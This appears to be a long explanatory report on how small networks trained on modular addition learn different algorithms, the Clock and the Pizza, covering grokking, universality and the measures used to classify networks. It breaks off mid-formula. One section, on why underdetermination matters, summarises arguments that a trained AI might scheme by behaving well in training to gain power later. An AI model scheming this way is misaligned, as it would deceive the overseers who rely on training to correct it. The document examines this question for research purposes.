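# Different algorithms learned for the same arithmetic task: what modular addition and group networks show about underdetermination

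## The tasks, the networks and the question

Neural networks trained on the same small table of sums can all learn to give the right answers, but researchers who have examined how such networks work report that different networks use different methods. The task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing by a fixed number (the modulus) and keeping the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks on this task and found that modest changes to the networks' design and starting weights led to different algorithms from the same training examples. They named the two most common ones the Clock, which adds the angles of two points on a circle, and the Pizza, which averages the two points and finds the slice of the disc that contains the average. Moisescu-Pareja,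 McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this finding in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding from their analysis that both kinds of network run the same algorithm.

### One network from input to answer

Zhong and colleagues used the modulus 59 throughout. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 58, so the full table of the task contains 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums and their answers. For a general modulus p, the table has p rows and p columns. Zhong and colleagues trained the network on a random 80% of the cells and kept the other 20% as a test set, to see whether it could complete sums it had not been trained on.

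If a = 50 and b = 20, the ordinary sum is 70, so the correct answer modulo 59 is 11. The standard network in these experiments is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in today's language models. It computes the answer in four steps.

1. **Embedding.** The network looks up a list of 128 numbers for each input. This list, or vector, is the input's embedding, and its length is the network's width. The embeddings start out random and take on structure only through training. The network adds a second vector to each, marking whether the input came first or second. Call the results $x_1$ and $x_2$.
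2. **Attention.** Four attention heads mix the two vectors. Head $j$ gives them weights $A_1^j$ and $A_2^j$, adds them in those proportions and passes the result through matrices of its own, so that the output of the whole step is $y = x_2 + \sum_j W_O^j W_V^j (A_1^j x_1 + A_2^j x_2)$. In ordinary attention the weights $A$ themselves depend on the inputs, which lets the network multiply one input by another. Zhong and colleagues also built a variant with constant attention, where both weights always equal 1 and the step can only add.
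3. **Hidden layer.** Each of 512 hidden units takes a weighted sum of the numbers in $y$, adds a constant and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU is the bend in an otherwise straight calculation. Without it, and with constant attention, the whole network would collapse into a single linear formula, and no such formula can solve modular addition.
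4. **Logits.** A last set of matrices turns $y$ and the output of the hidden units into 59 scores, one for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. The highest one is the network's prediction, and in a successfully trained network the highest score for 50 and 20 belongs to 11.

The matrices and vectors in these steps contain roughly 210,000 adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. On each pass through the training set, the training program computes the loss, a measure of how far the logits are from favouring the correct answers, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Weight decay also pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, which disfavours solutions that need large weights. Zhong and colleagues trained each network for 20,000 passes and discarded the minority of runs that had not reached 100% accuracy on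 the test set. The networks they compared therefore agree on every answer, but they can differ in the size of their logits and in how they compute them.

A training run trains a network once, from its random starting point to its final weights. The run's settings are the experimenter's choices apart from the seed, such as the architecture, the width, the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and the strength of the weight decay. The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and often the split of the table into training and test sets. Two runs with the same settings and different seeds therefore differ only by chance. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which covers modular addition with the modulus 31, the split stayed fixed and the seed changed only the initial weights, yet the full sets of logits from different seeds correlated at just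 0.446. This low correlation does not establish that the networks used different methods, since two networks could follow the same method with different numbers filled in.

Even the seed does not fully determine whether a network succeeds on the test set. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 weights, reports that the same seed can succeed or fail depending on the order in which the computer adds up numbers or the device that runs the training. These changes had no detectable effect on the average success rate.

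### Why researchers study small tables

In modular addition, an experimenter can list every input and its correct output, whereas nobody can list all the inputs a language model might receive, or write down the correct output for many of them. The experimenter can run a trained network on all 3,481 pairs, check every answer and record the activity of every hidden unit. Two networks that answer every pair correctly behave identically on every input the task has, so any difference between them must be internal.

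In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on tables for a dozen operations and presented each number as an abstract symbol. The symbol for 50 does not indicate that the number is even or larger than 20, so a network can learn such facts only from how symbols combine in the training examples. Power and colleagues compared the task to filling in a Sudoku. They also noted that each experiment runs quickly on a single graphics processor, which is why later researchers could train hundreds of networks and count the outcomes.

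Modular addition is an example of a group operation. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set, an identity element that leaves the others unchanged, and an inverse for each element that undoes it. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, where the rule is to carry out one rearrangement after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on several groups, so they could test whether a finding about addition holds for related tasks.

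These tasks are convenient to study, but they are unusual in having an exact rule, no noise and a great deal of symmetry. Results about them do not automatically carry over to networks trained on text.

### Grokking

Interest in these tables began with grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues, then at OpenAI, gave it this name after training a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network answered nearly all training examples correctly within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the remaining examples stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near one million. Networks with less training data took longer to reach high test accuracy. For the rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing one more percent of the data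 lengthened the median time to success by 40–50%.

Grokking disappears if the model size, weight decay or amount of data is not right, according to an explainer by Google's PAIR team. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced grokking to the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, training loss is shaped like an L and test loss like a U, so a network with large weights can fit its training examples perfectly but fail on unseen ones until its weights shrink. The researchers used this account to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tables.

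Whether grokking requires weight decay is not fully settled. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run, and the network still generalised. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that their one-layer networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). The two experiments differed in network depth, task and length of training, so the results do not contradict each other.

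### Taking a network apart

Nanda and colleagues also gave the first full account of what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer, much like the one described above, on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs for the modulus 113. They then reverse engineered it, using its weights and internal activity to work out how it turns inputs into outputs, step by step.

They found that the embedding consisted almost entirely of sine and cosine waves, and that later parts of the network used only five of the 56 possible frequencies (a frequency is the number of times the inputs wrap around a circle). From this they conjectured an algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues later named the Clock. To test it, they replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with the formulas the conjecture assigned to them. The loss rose by 3%, and accuracy did not change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from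 the logits made performance much worse, while deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, as if the rest had been noise. Passing a substitution test like this is much stronger evidence for an explanation than matching a plot.

They used the same tools to study grokking. The network memorised its training examples in about 1,400 passes. It then developed the general method until about pass 9,400, while test performance stayed poor. The test loss fell only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers, so the sudden improvement was the last stage of a gradual process. The training examples alone did not distinguish memorising from adding, because the network had fitted them by pass 1,400 and still fitted them at the end.

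Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four more seeds and found the same general algorithm each time, but with different frequencies. Taken alone, their paper suggests that networks trained on modular addition learn one algorithm, with frequencies that vary by seed.

### The universality hypothesis

Whether separately trained networks end up alike is an older question. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random initial weights. All four scored between 58.65% and 58.84% on the same benchmark. The researchers then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity was most correlated with it. In the first layer, the correlations for these pairs ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Some features, meaning properties of the input to which a unit or group of units responds,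 appeared in several networks, while others appeared in only one.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned the question into a hypothesis, which they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit here is a part of a network, with its weights, that carries out an identifiable step. Their evidence came from image networks, where, for example, units that detect curves appeared in four architectures. They called this evidence anecdotal and said more comparative work was needed to show whether such cases were typical. They also drew a comparison to biology, asking whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had cells with entirely different parts. If universality fails, researchers may have to concentrate on a few important models and study each one separately.

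Chughtai and colleagues wrote that if the universality hypothesis holds, lessons from toy networks should transfer to the large models people use. If it fails, they argued, researchers should shift their effort towards automated tools that work on those models directly. They distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, in which similar runs learn the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which runs share only general principles.

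The Clock and the Pizza drew so much attention because networks with the same examples, the same perfect score and almost the same design had apparently learned different circuits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat this 2023 result as the apparent counterexample to the universality hypothesis, and present their own analysis as restoring the possibility that the hypothesis is true.

Recent evidence from language models points to smaller differences of the same sort. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and five models with the same design and training but different seeds. The task was to identify the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. For each model, the researchers tested all 16,384 subsets of its 14 most influential attention heads to find the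 smallest set that carries the relevant information with a success rate above 95%. Models that differed only in seed needed either two or three heads, which is a difference in circuit size but far from a difference in algorithm.

### Why the question reached the debate on scheming

Here, an AI system schemes if it behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the probability at about 25% that a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model, trained with standard methods and aware of its situation, would perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power. One argument he discusses, the counting argument, is roughly that training is more likely to produce a schemer because many different goals would lead a schemer to earn high reward, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific ones. The argument assumes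 underdetermination, meaning that the training data is compatible with more than one internal computation. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects the step from "more numerous" to "more likely", which is a separate question from whether the assumption holds. Arithmetic networks are useful for studying the assumption because they are among the few networks where researchers can check every input and then examine the internal computation.

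This report addresses three questions. The first is whether networks trained on the same table learn different computations, or whether researchers have described one computation in different ways. The second is whether runs that do differ use different algorithms or differ only in details such as the choice of frequencies, and whether the settings or the seed cause the difference. The third is what, if anything, the answers imply for much larger systems, which have too many possible inputs to list.

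## The Clock algorithm and the Pizza algorithm

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both start by placing each number on a circle and finish by scoring every candidate answer with a cosine. To combine the two inputs, the Clock multiplies the coordinates of one point by those of the other, while the Pizza adds the two points and then takes absolute values.

### Numbers on a circle

Both algorithms represent a number $a$ by the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ on a circle of radius 1, with $w = 2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is the frequency. On a clock face, $p$ is 12 and $k$ is 1, so adding one hour moves the hand a twelfth of the way round. With $p = 59$ and $k = 17$, the circle has 59 evenly spaced positions, and adding 1 to a number moves its point forward by 17 of them. The number 8 is therefore at position 18, because 17 × 8 = 136, which is two full turns (118 positions) plus 18.

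Circles suit modular addition because angles start again after a full turn, just as remainders start again after $p$. If a network adds the angle of $a$ to the angle of $b$, it gets the angle of $(a + b) \bmod p$ without a separate step to take the remainder. Since $p = 59$ is prime, any frequency from 1 to 58 gives every number its own position on the circle, and the frequency determines their order. Frequencies $k$ and $59 - k$ produce mirror images of the same circle, so there are 29 distinct circles.

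In a trained network, the circles lie within embeddings of 128 numbers. Zhong and colleagues found them with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. When they plotted the 59 embeddings along the two directions of greatest variation, the points usually formed a circle, and further pairs of directions gave more circles. Their main example of a Pizza network has three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44.

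The scoring step is also common to both algorithms. Suppose the network has somehow computed the point at angle $w(a+b)$. For each candidate answer $c$, it multiplies the two coordinates of that point by $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ and adds the results, which gives

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c).$$

This score equals 1 when $c$ is the correct answer and is smaller for every other $c$. For a given $c$, $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants, so the network can store them in its last matrices and needs no further nonlinear step. The hard part is finding the angle $w(a+b)$ from the points for $a$ and $b$.

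### The Clock

The Clock gets there with the addition formulas from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

For example, 8 + 37 = 45 modulo 59. At frequency 17, the number 8 is at position 18, with coordinates (−0.34, 0.94), and 37 is at position 39, with coordinates (−0.53, −0.85). The first formula gives 0.98 and the second gives −0.21. These are the coordinates of position 57, which is 18 + 39. The number 45 is also at position 57, because 17 × 45 = 765, which is 57 modulo 59.

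Every term in these formulas multiplies a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. A weighted sum with fixed weights cannot produce such a product, but ordinary attention can, because its weights depend on the inputs.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how this happens in their network for the modulus 113. In each of the four heads, the attention weight on $a$ was approximately $0.5 + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb) + \beta(\sin wa - \sin wb)$ for a single frequency, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed between heads. This formula explained about 98% or more of the variance in every head. When a head multiplies a weight that contains $\cos wb$ by a vector that contains $\cos wa$, the output contains the product $\cos wa \cos wb$.

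Only two of the four heads did this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two heads' weights added up to almost exactly 1 for every input, and their output matrices were nearly identical, so together they only made the embeddings larger. The network used five frequencies, so its Clock algorithm must get the products for the remaining three mainly from the hidden layer.

The products are present after the hidden layer, wherever they arise. For frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues found that the hidden layer's output in the relevant direction was roughly $44.6\cos wa\cos wb - 43.6\sin wa\sin wb$. The addition formula requires the two coefficients to be equal in size, and these differ by about 2%. Across all five frequencies, a multiple of $\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$ explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in these directions. When they replaced the network's logits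 with a weighted sum of the five cosines $\cos w(a+b-c)$, the test loss fell to about a fifth of the original.

### Why one circle is not enough

A single circle is enough in principle to identify the correct answer, since only that answer scores exactly 1, but its neighbours score almost as much. On the frequency-17 circle, the answers 38 and 52 are one position either side of 45, and both score 0.994. A small error in the network's arithmetic could put one of them ahead.

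A second circle helps because it puts the numbers in a different order. On the frequency-3 circle, 38 and 52 are each 21 positions from 45 and score −0.62. If the three circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44 count equally, the Clock gives 45 a total of 3, while 38 and 52 each get 0.56. The next-highest totals are now 1.94, for 6 and 25, so the gap between 45 and the next-highest number has grown from less than 0.01 to more than 1.

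Nanda and colleagues give the same explanation for their own network. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both of these frequencies but −0.65 at frequency 52.

### The Pizza

The Pizza starts from the average of the two points. Two more school identities, for $\cos x + \cos y$ and $\sin x + \sin y$, turn the average into

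$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the factor in front is a signed length that depends only on their difference. A network with constant attention can easily compute the average, since this only requires addition.

The Pizza algorithm is named after the way it divides a disc into slices. On a clock face, the pairs 2 + 3, 1 + 4, 12 + 5, 11 + 6, 10 + 7 and 9 + 8 all give 5. The averages of these pairs lie at different points on one straight line through the centre of the clock, from half past two to half past eight. Each of the twelve answers has its own line, and the regions closest to each line divide the disc into 24 slices, two for each answer, on opposite sides. To find the answer, the network has to work out which pair of slices contains the average.

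The direction of the average is only half the angle the network needs, so it must double the angle. Doubling also merges the two opposite slices, since twice 2.5 is 5, and twice 8.5 is 17, which is 5 on a clock. Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values can do this approximately, because for every angle $t$

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t.$$

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. Absolute values discard the sign, so opposite ends of a line give the same result.

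Write $(x, y)$ for the coordinates of the average. The Pizza then computes

$$|x| - |y| \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b)$$
$$\frac{|x+y|}{\sqrt 2} - \frac{|x-y|}{\sqrt 2} \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\sin w(a+b).$$

The second line is the same trick with the axes turned by 45°. The usual scoring step then gives each candidate answer the logit

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

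The Clock's logit is $\cos w(a+b-c)$, and the Pizza's is the same expression multiplied by the distance from the centre to the average of the two embeddings.

Two ReLU hidden units compute each absolute value. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The formulas above use four absolute values, so they need eight hidden units per circle.

For 8 and 37 at frequency 17, the average of the two points is (−0.43, 0.05). It is 0.44 from the centre and points towards position 28.5, which is half of 57. The absolute-value formulas give (0.39, −0.07), while doubling the angle exactly would give (0.43, −0.09). The vector from the formulas points towards position 57.4. The nearest whole position is 57, so this circle still gives 45.

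#### How real hidden units double the angle

The eight-unit version is a textbook construction. It turns the direction by up to about 3.2°, slightly more than half the 6.1° between neighbouring positions, so with only one circle it would sometimes pick a neighbouring position. Trained networks use more units. Zhong and colleagues analysed a simpler network, which adds the two embeddings and passes them through two ReLU layers with no attention. For its main circle it used 44 units in the first layer, and their weighted sum closely followed a cosine of twice the angle. The second ReLU layer did nothing useful, since accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell slightly when the researchers removed it.

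Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained why a large number of units works so well. Each hidden unit in a constant-attention network has a phase $\phi$, an angle that fixes the direction in which an average activates it most. They found that the unit's output weights carry almost exactly twice that phase. Leaving aside the factor for the distance from the centre, the sum over all units then approximates an integral with a known value:

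$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Each unit contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. In the network studied most closely, the sum of the rectangles was within 3–5% of the integral for all four frequencies. Another 150 networks were trained with different seeds. In 100 of the 151, every hidden unit's input frequency matched its output frequency, and the error was below 10% for 82% of the circles in those 100 networks.

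The integral also shows that the doubling comes entirely from the absolute-value part of the ReLU. A ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value, since $\text{ReLU}(x) = (x + |x|)/2$, and the straight-line half contributes nothing to the integral. An experiment in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) supports this. The researchers trained a network with ReLU and then replaced the ReLU with other functions. The network still worked with several of them, but accuracy dropped to nearly zero with $x$ or $x^3$, which reverse their sign when the input does and so have no part that behaves like an absolute value.

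### Near-opposite pairs

The Pizza algorithm's weakness is its extra factor, which is zero when $a$ and $b$ are at opposite points on a circle. Their average is then the centre, which every slice shares. On a clock face, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both pairs average to the centre. With 59 positions, no two points are exactly opposite, but on each circle, 4 of the 59 possible differences between $a$ and $b$ give a factor below 0.1.

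The pair 8 and 37 is one of these cases at frequency 3. The table gives the two numbers' positions on each of the three circles, how many positions apart they are, and how strongly each algorithm supports the correct answer, 45.

| Frequency | Position of 8 | Position of 37 | Positions apart | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 18 | 39 | 21 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 24 | 52 | 28 | 1 | 0.08 |
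| 44 | 57 | 35 | 22 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Total | | | | 3 | 0.91 |

At frequency 3 the two points are 28 positions apart, almost opposite each other (29.5 would be exactly opposite), so that circle contributes almost nothing and nearly all of the score comes from the other two. The correct answer still scores highest, at 0.91, but the closest wrong answers, 10 and 21, reach 0.70. The Pizza's margin on this pair is therefore about 0.2, compared with about 1.06 for the Clock. For a pair of equal numbers, such as 8 + 8, all three factors are 1 and the two algorithms give identical scores.

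Using several circles helps a Pizza network separate the correct answer from its neighbours, as it does in the Clock. It also lets the other circles compensate when the midpoint of an input pair falls near the centre of one circle.

### The evidence from Model A and Model B

Zhong and colleagues developed their case on two trained networks. Model A is a one-layer transformer with constant attention, and Model B is the same kind of network with ordinary, learned attention. They concluded that Model A runs the Pizza and Model B runs the Clock. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels, but all of its data points this way.)

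#### Gradient symmetry

A gradient measures how much a score changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. Zhong and colleagues measured the gradients of each logit with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. The Clock multiplies the two embedded points, so the effect of changing one depends on where the other is, and the two gradients generally differ. The Pizza adds the points before doing anything else, so changing either one has the same effect. On a scale where 100% means that the two gradients point the same way, Model A scored 99.37% and Model B scored 33.36%.

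This rules out the Clock for Model A, but it is weak evidence for the Pizza in particular. A network with constant attention adds its two inputs using the same matrices regardless of what it computes afterward, so its design largely guarantees a high score.

#### Correct logits

The second test compares the logit for the correct answer across all 3,481 pairs. The Clock's formula gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair, while the Pizza's formula gives it a logit that depends on $a - b$. In Model A, the correct logits were roughly the same for all pairs with the same difference but varied strongly between differences. Model B did not have this pattern. Zhong and colleagues later turned this test and the gradient test into numerical measures and used them to classify many more networks.

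*The Clock and the Pizza* also proves that any linear combination of $\cos x$, $\sin x$, $\cos y$ and $\sin y$ that stays the same when $x$ and $y$ are swapped equals $\cos((x-y)/2)$ times some function of $x + y$. A network that places its inputs on a circle and treats them alike will therefore tend to have this factor, however its hidden units are arranged. For this reason, the paper identifies the Pizza by the pattern in the logits rather than by the exact arrangement of the hidden units.

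#### Isolating the circles

In the third test, the researchers kept one circle of the embedding at a time, deleted the rest of the embedding, and ran the remaining layers of the network unchanged. For each circle in Model A, they compared all of the network's logits, for both right and wrong answers, with the two formulas.

| Circle in Model A | Variance explained by the Clock formula | Variance explained by the Pizza formula |
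|---|---|---|
| Frequency 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| Frequency 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| Frequency 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The Clock and Pizza formulas differ by only one factor, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza formula perfectly. The 75% it explains here is therefore not partial support for the Clock. The informative result is that the Pizza formula leaves less than 1% unexplained.

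Accuracy after isolation also matched the two formulas, which predict that a Clock circle is equally strong on every pair while a Pizza circle fails near the centre. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of $a - b$. With its six largest principal components, which form the three circles, it reached 91.4%. Model B's accuracy did not depend on $a - b$, and it reached 100% with six components.

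When a single circle was isolated in Model B, the correct logits varied with the sum $a + b$, a dependence the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but scores the candidates imperfectly once the other circles are missing.

There is less direct evidence that Model B uses the Clock than that Model A uses the Pizza, because the comparison of formulas covers only Model A. Model B is labeled a Clock because it lacks the Pizza's distinguishing features and resembles the network that Nanda and colleagues had reverse engineered. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later downloaded the same two networks, found a Pizza-like disc in both, and concluded that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice.

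*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also examines Model A's individual hidden units. It labels frequency 44 as 15, since the two are mirror images modulo 59. The activity of units at this frequency repeats about every four inputs, because 59/15 is 3.93, so a unit that is strongly active for some value of $a$ is also active for $a + 4$ and $a - 4$.

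### Accompanying circles

Model A's embedding also contains three fainter circles, each with double the frequency of one of the main circles. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together. The numbers 8 and 37 are 28 positions apart on the frequency-3 circle but only 3 apart on the frequency-6 circle, so their average there is close to the rim.

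The average of the two points on the doubled circle is $\cos w(a-b)$ times $(\cos w(a+b), \sin w(a+b))$, so the direction is already correct and the network has no angle left to double. It only needs to flip the sign, which gives the logit

$$-\cos w(a-b)\cos w(a+b-c).$$

For points at opposite ends of the main circle, $\cos w(a-b)$ is −1, so the accompanying circle supports the correct answer at full strength. For 8 and 37 at frequency 3, its strength is 0.99, compared with 0.08 for the main circle. The formula explained more than 97% of the variance for each isolated accompanying circle in Model A.

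For equal inputs, however, the accompanying circle has strength −1 and works against the correct answer, so it has to be weaker than the main circle. At half strength, the combined factor for the two circles stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, whereas the main circle's own factor ranges from nearly 0 to 1. A Pizza with a suitably weighted accompanying circle therefore produces output close to a Clock's, since its support for the correct answer hardly depends on $a - b$.

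Model A makes little use of its three accompanying circles. Alone they give 16.7% accuracy, and removing them from the finished network lowers its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. The 99.7% is higher than the 91.4% for six components, probably because the stricter six-component test also deletes the small remaining parts of the embedding. Accompanying circles mattered more earlier in training. After 600 passes, removing one from a constant-attention network cut its accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the main circles grow from starting weights that happen to favour them, and that the accompanying circles then form to cover their weak spots. They suggest that weight decay shrinks the accompanying circles once the network can do without them. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, but it later faded.

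In other networks the doubled frequencies remain important. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main constant-attention network, with no circles removed. The Clock formula had an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.98, and the Pizza formula had 0.86. When they counted only the contribution of the absolute-value half of the ReLUs, the Pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85.

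The doubled frequencies account for the discrepancy. In about 84% of the hidden units across Yip and colleagues' networks, the second-strongest frequency was exactly twice the strongest. They derived what this second frequency adds to the logits, and the result matches the expression for accompanying circles up to a constant. The hidden layer doubles angles, as the Pizza algorithm requires, and the doubled frequencies then compensate for the weak spots, so the final logits look like those of a Clock.

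This does not contradict the 99% fit for Model A, because that fit came from isolated circles, and isolating a circle removes the doubled frequencies. The training settings may explain why Model A relied so little on those frequencies. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 and 20,000 passes, while Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 and 10,000 passes. If weight decay prunes the accompanying circles, as Zhong and colleagues suspect, networks trained with weaker decay should keep more of them. Neither group tested this directly.

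## What the settings decide and what the seed decides

The phrase "variation across training runs" often covers the effects of both the settings and the seed. In modular addition, the settings mostly determine whether a network resembles the Clock or the Pizza and how many circles it uses, while the seed determines which circles. Near the border between the two algorithms, the seed may also affect which one a network resembles, but the experiments that mapped the border did not measure this directly.

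### Two measures for sorting networks

Zhong and colleagues sorted the networks in their larger experiments with numerical versions of the gradient test and the correct-logit test.

The first measure, gradient symmetricity, is

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\text{sim}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right).$$

$Q_{abc}$ is the logit for the candidate answer $c$ when the inputs are $a$ and $b$, and $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings of the inputs. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The set $S$ is a random sample of 100 of the 205,379 possible triples. A network that adds its embeddings before doing anything else scores close to 1.

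Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of the correct answers. If $L_{i,j}$ is the correct answer's logit for the inputs $i$ and $j$, then

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\text{std}\left(L_{i,i+d}\mid i\right)}{\text{std}\left(L_{i,j}\mid i,j\right)}.$$

The numerator is the standard deviation (std) of the correct logits among input pairs with the same difference $d$, averaged over the 59 differences. The denominator is the standard deviation over all 3,481 pairs. In a pure Pizza network, pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so $q$ is 0. If the difference does not affect the logit, $q$ is close to 1. Model A scores 0.17 and Model B 0.85. According to Zhong and colleagues, Pizza networks typically fall between 0 and 0.4, and Clock networks between 0.4 and 1.

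The square of $q$ is easier to interpret than $q$ itself. It is roughly the share of the variation in the correct logits that the difference between the inputs leaves unexplained, provided the spread is similar at every difference. This share is about 3% for Model A and 72% for Model B. It is 16% at $q = 0.4$, where the two ranges meet, so the difference can still explain about 84% of the variation in a network just on the Clock side of the border.

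Distance irrelevance also ignores the size of the variation. An ideal Clock gives every pair the same correct logit, so its score would be zero divided by zero, and the scores of real Clock networks reflect their imperfections. A Pizza whose accompanying circles almost cancel its weak spots also has nearly constant correct logits, but it would score close to 0 because the little variation that remains depends on the difference between the inputs.

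When the two measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of a Pizza. They use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out the Clock. In their main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity near 1.

### Attention, width and depth

To study what lies between Model A's constant attention and Model B's ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate, $\alpha$, which replaces each head's attention matrix $M$ with

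$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. An attention rate of 0 gives Model A's design and a rate of 1 gives Model B's. Ordinary attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so the mixed weights lie between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The part of a weight that responds to the inputs can therefore vary by at most $\alpha$, which limits how much multiplication the attention step can do.

They ran three sweeps, drawing the attention rate at random between 0 and 1 for every run:

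- one-layer networks with a width of 128;
- one-layer networks with a random width between 32 and 512;
- networks of two, three or four layers with a width of 128.

The number of hidden units was always four times the width, so the widest networks had 2,048 of them.

Among the one-layer networks of width 128, those with low attention rates had Pizza-like scores on both measures, and those with high rates had Clock-like scores, with a clear transition in between. When the width also varied, the border between the two regions was close to a straight line, and wider networks needed higher attention rates to score as Clock-like.

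Zhong and colleagues explain the shift by the relative strength of the linear layers and attention. Widening a network makes its linear layers more capable because they output longer vectors, while each attention weight remains a single number. This explanation fits the data, but the sweeps do not test it separately from other effects of width. Another experiment supports the trend. With ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, well beyond the sweep's range, they obtained a Pizza "after several tries", with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Networks with ordinary attention can therefore learn either a Clock or a Pizza.

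The measures change continuously across the border, so some networks have intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these networks may be hybrids, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. This is plausible because a network has several circles that operate largely independently, but an intermediate score could also come from circles that are all halfway between the two formulas.

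The same two types and the same transition still appeared when the researchers replaced ReLU with GeLU (a smoother function), gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign as a third input.

Changing how the network combines its two inputs had a large effect. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks without attention. Among those that added the two embeddings, networks with two hidden layers were more Pizza-like than networks with one. One-layer networks that instead concatenated the embeddings tended to have very high distance irrelevance. By that measure alone they would look like Clocks, even though they have no attention with which to multiply. Their logit patterns resembled a Clock's but did not match it. High distance irrelevance is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the Clock's particular computation.

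### Runs without clean circles

The border between Pizza and Clock describes only a minority of the trained networks. Before plotting it, Zhong and colleagues removed every network whose embeddings did not form clean circles. They defined circularity as

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{l=1}^{4}\max_{k}\left(\frac{2}{p\sum_j v_{l,j}^2}\left|\sum_{j} v_{l,j}\,e^{2\pi i jk/p}\right|^2\right),$$

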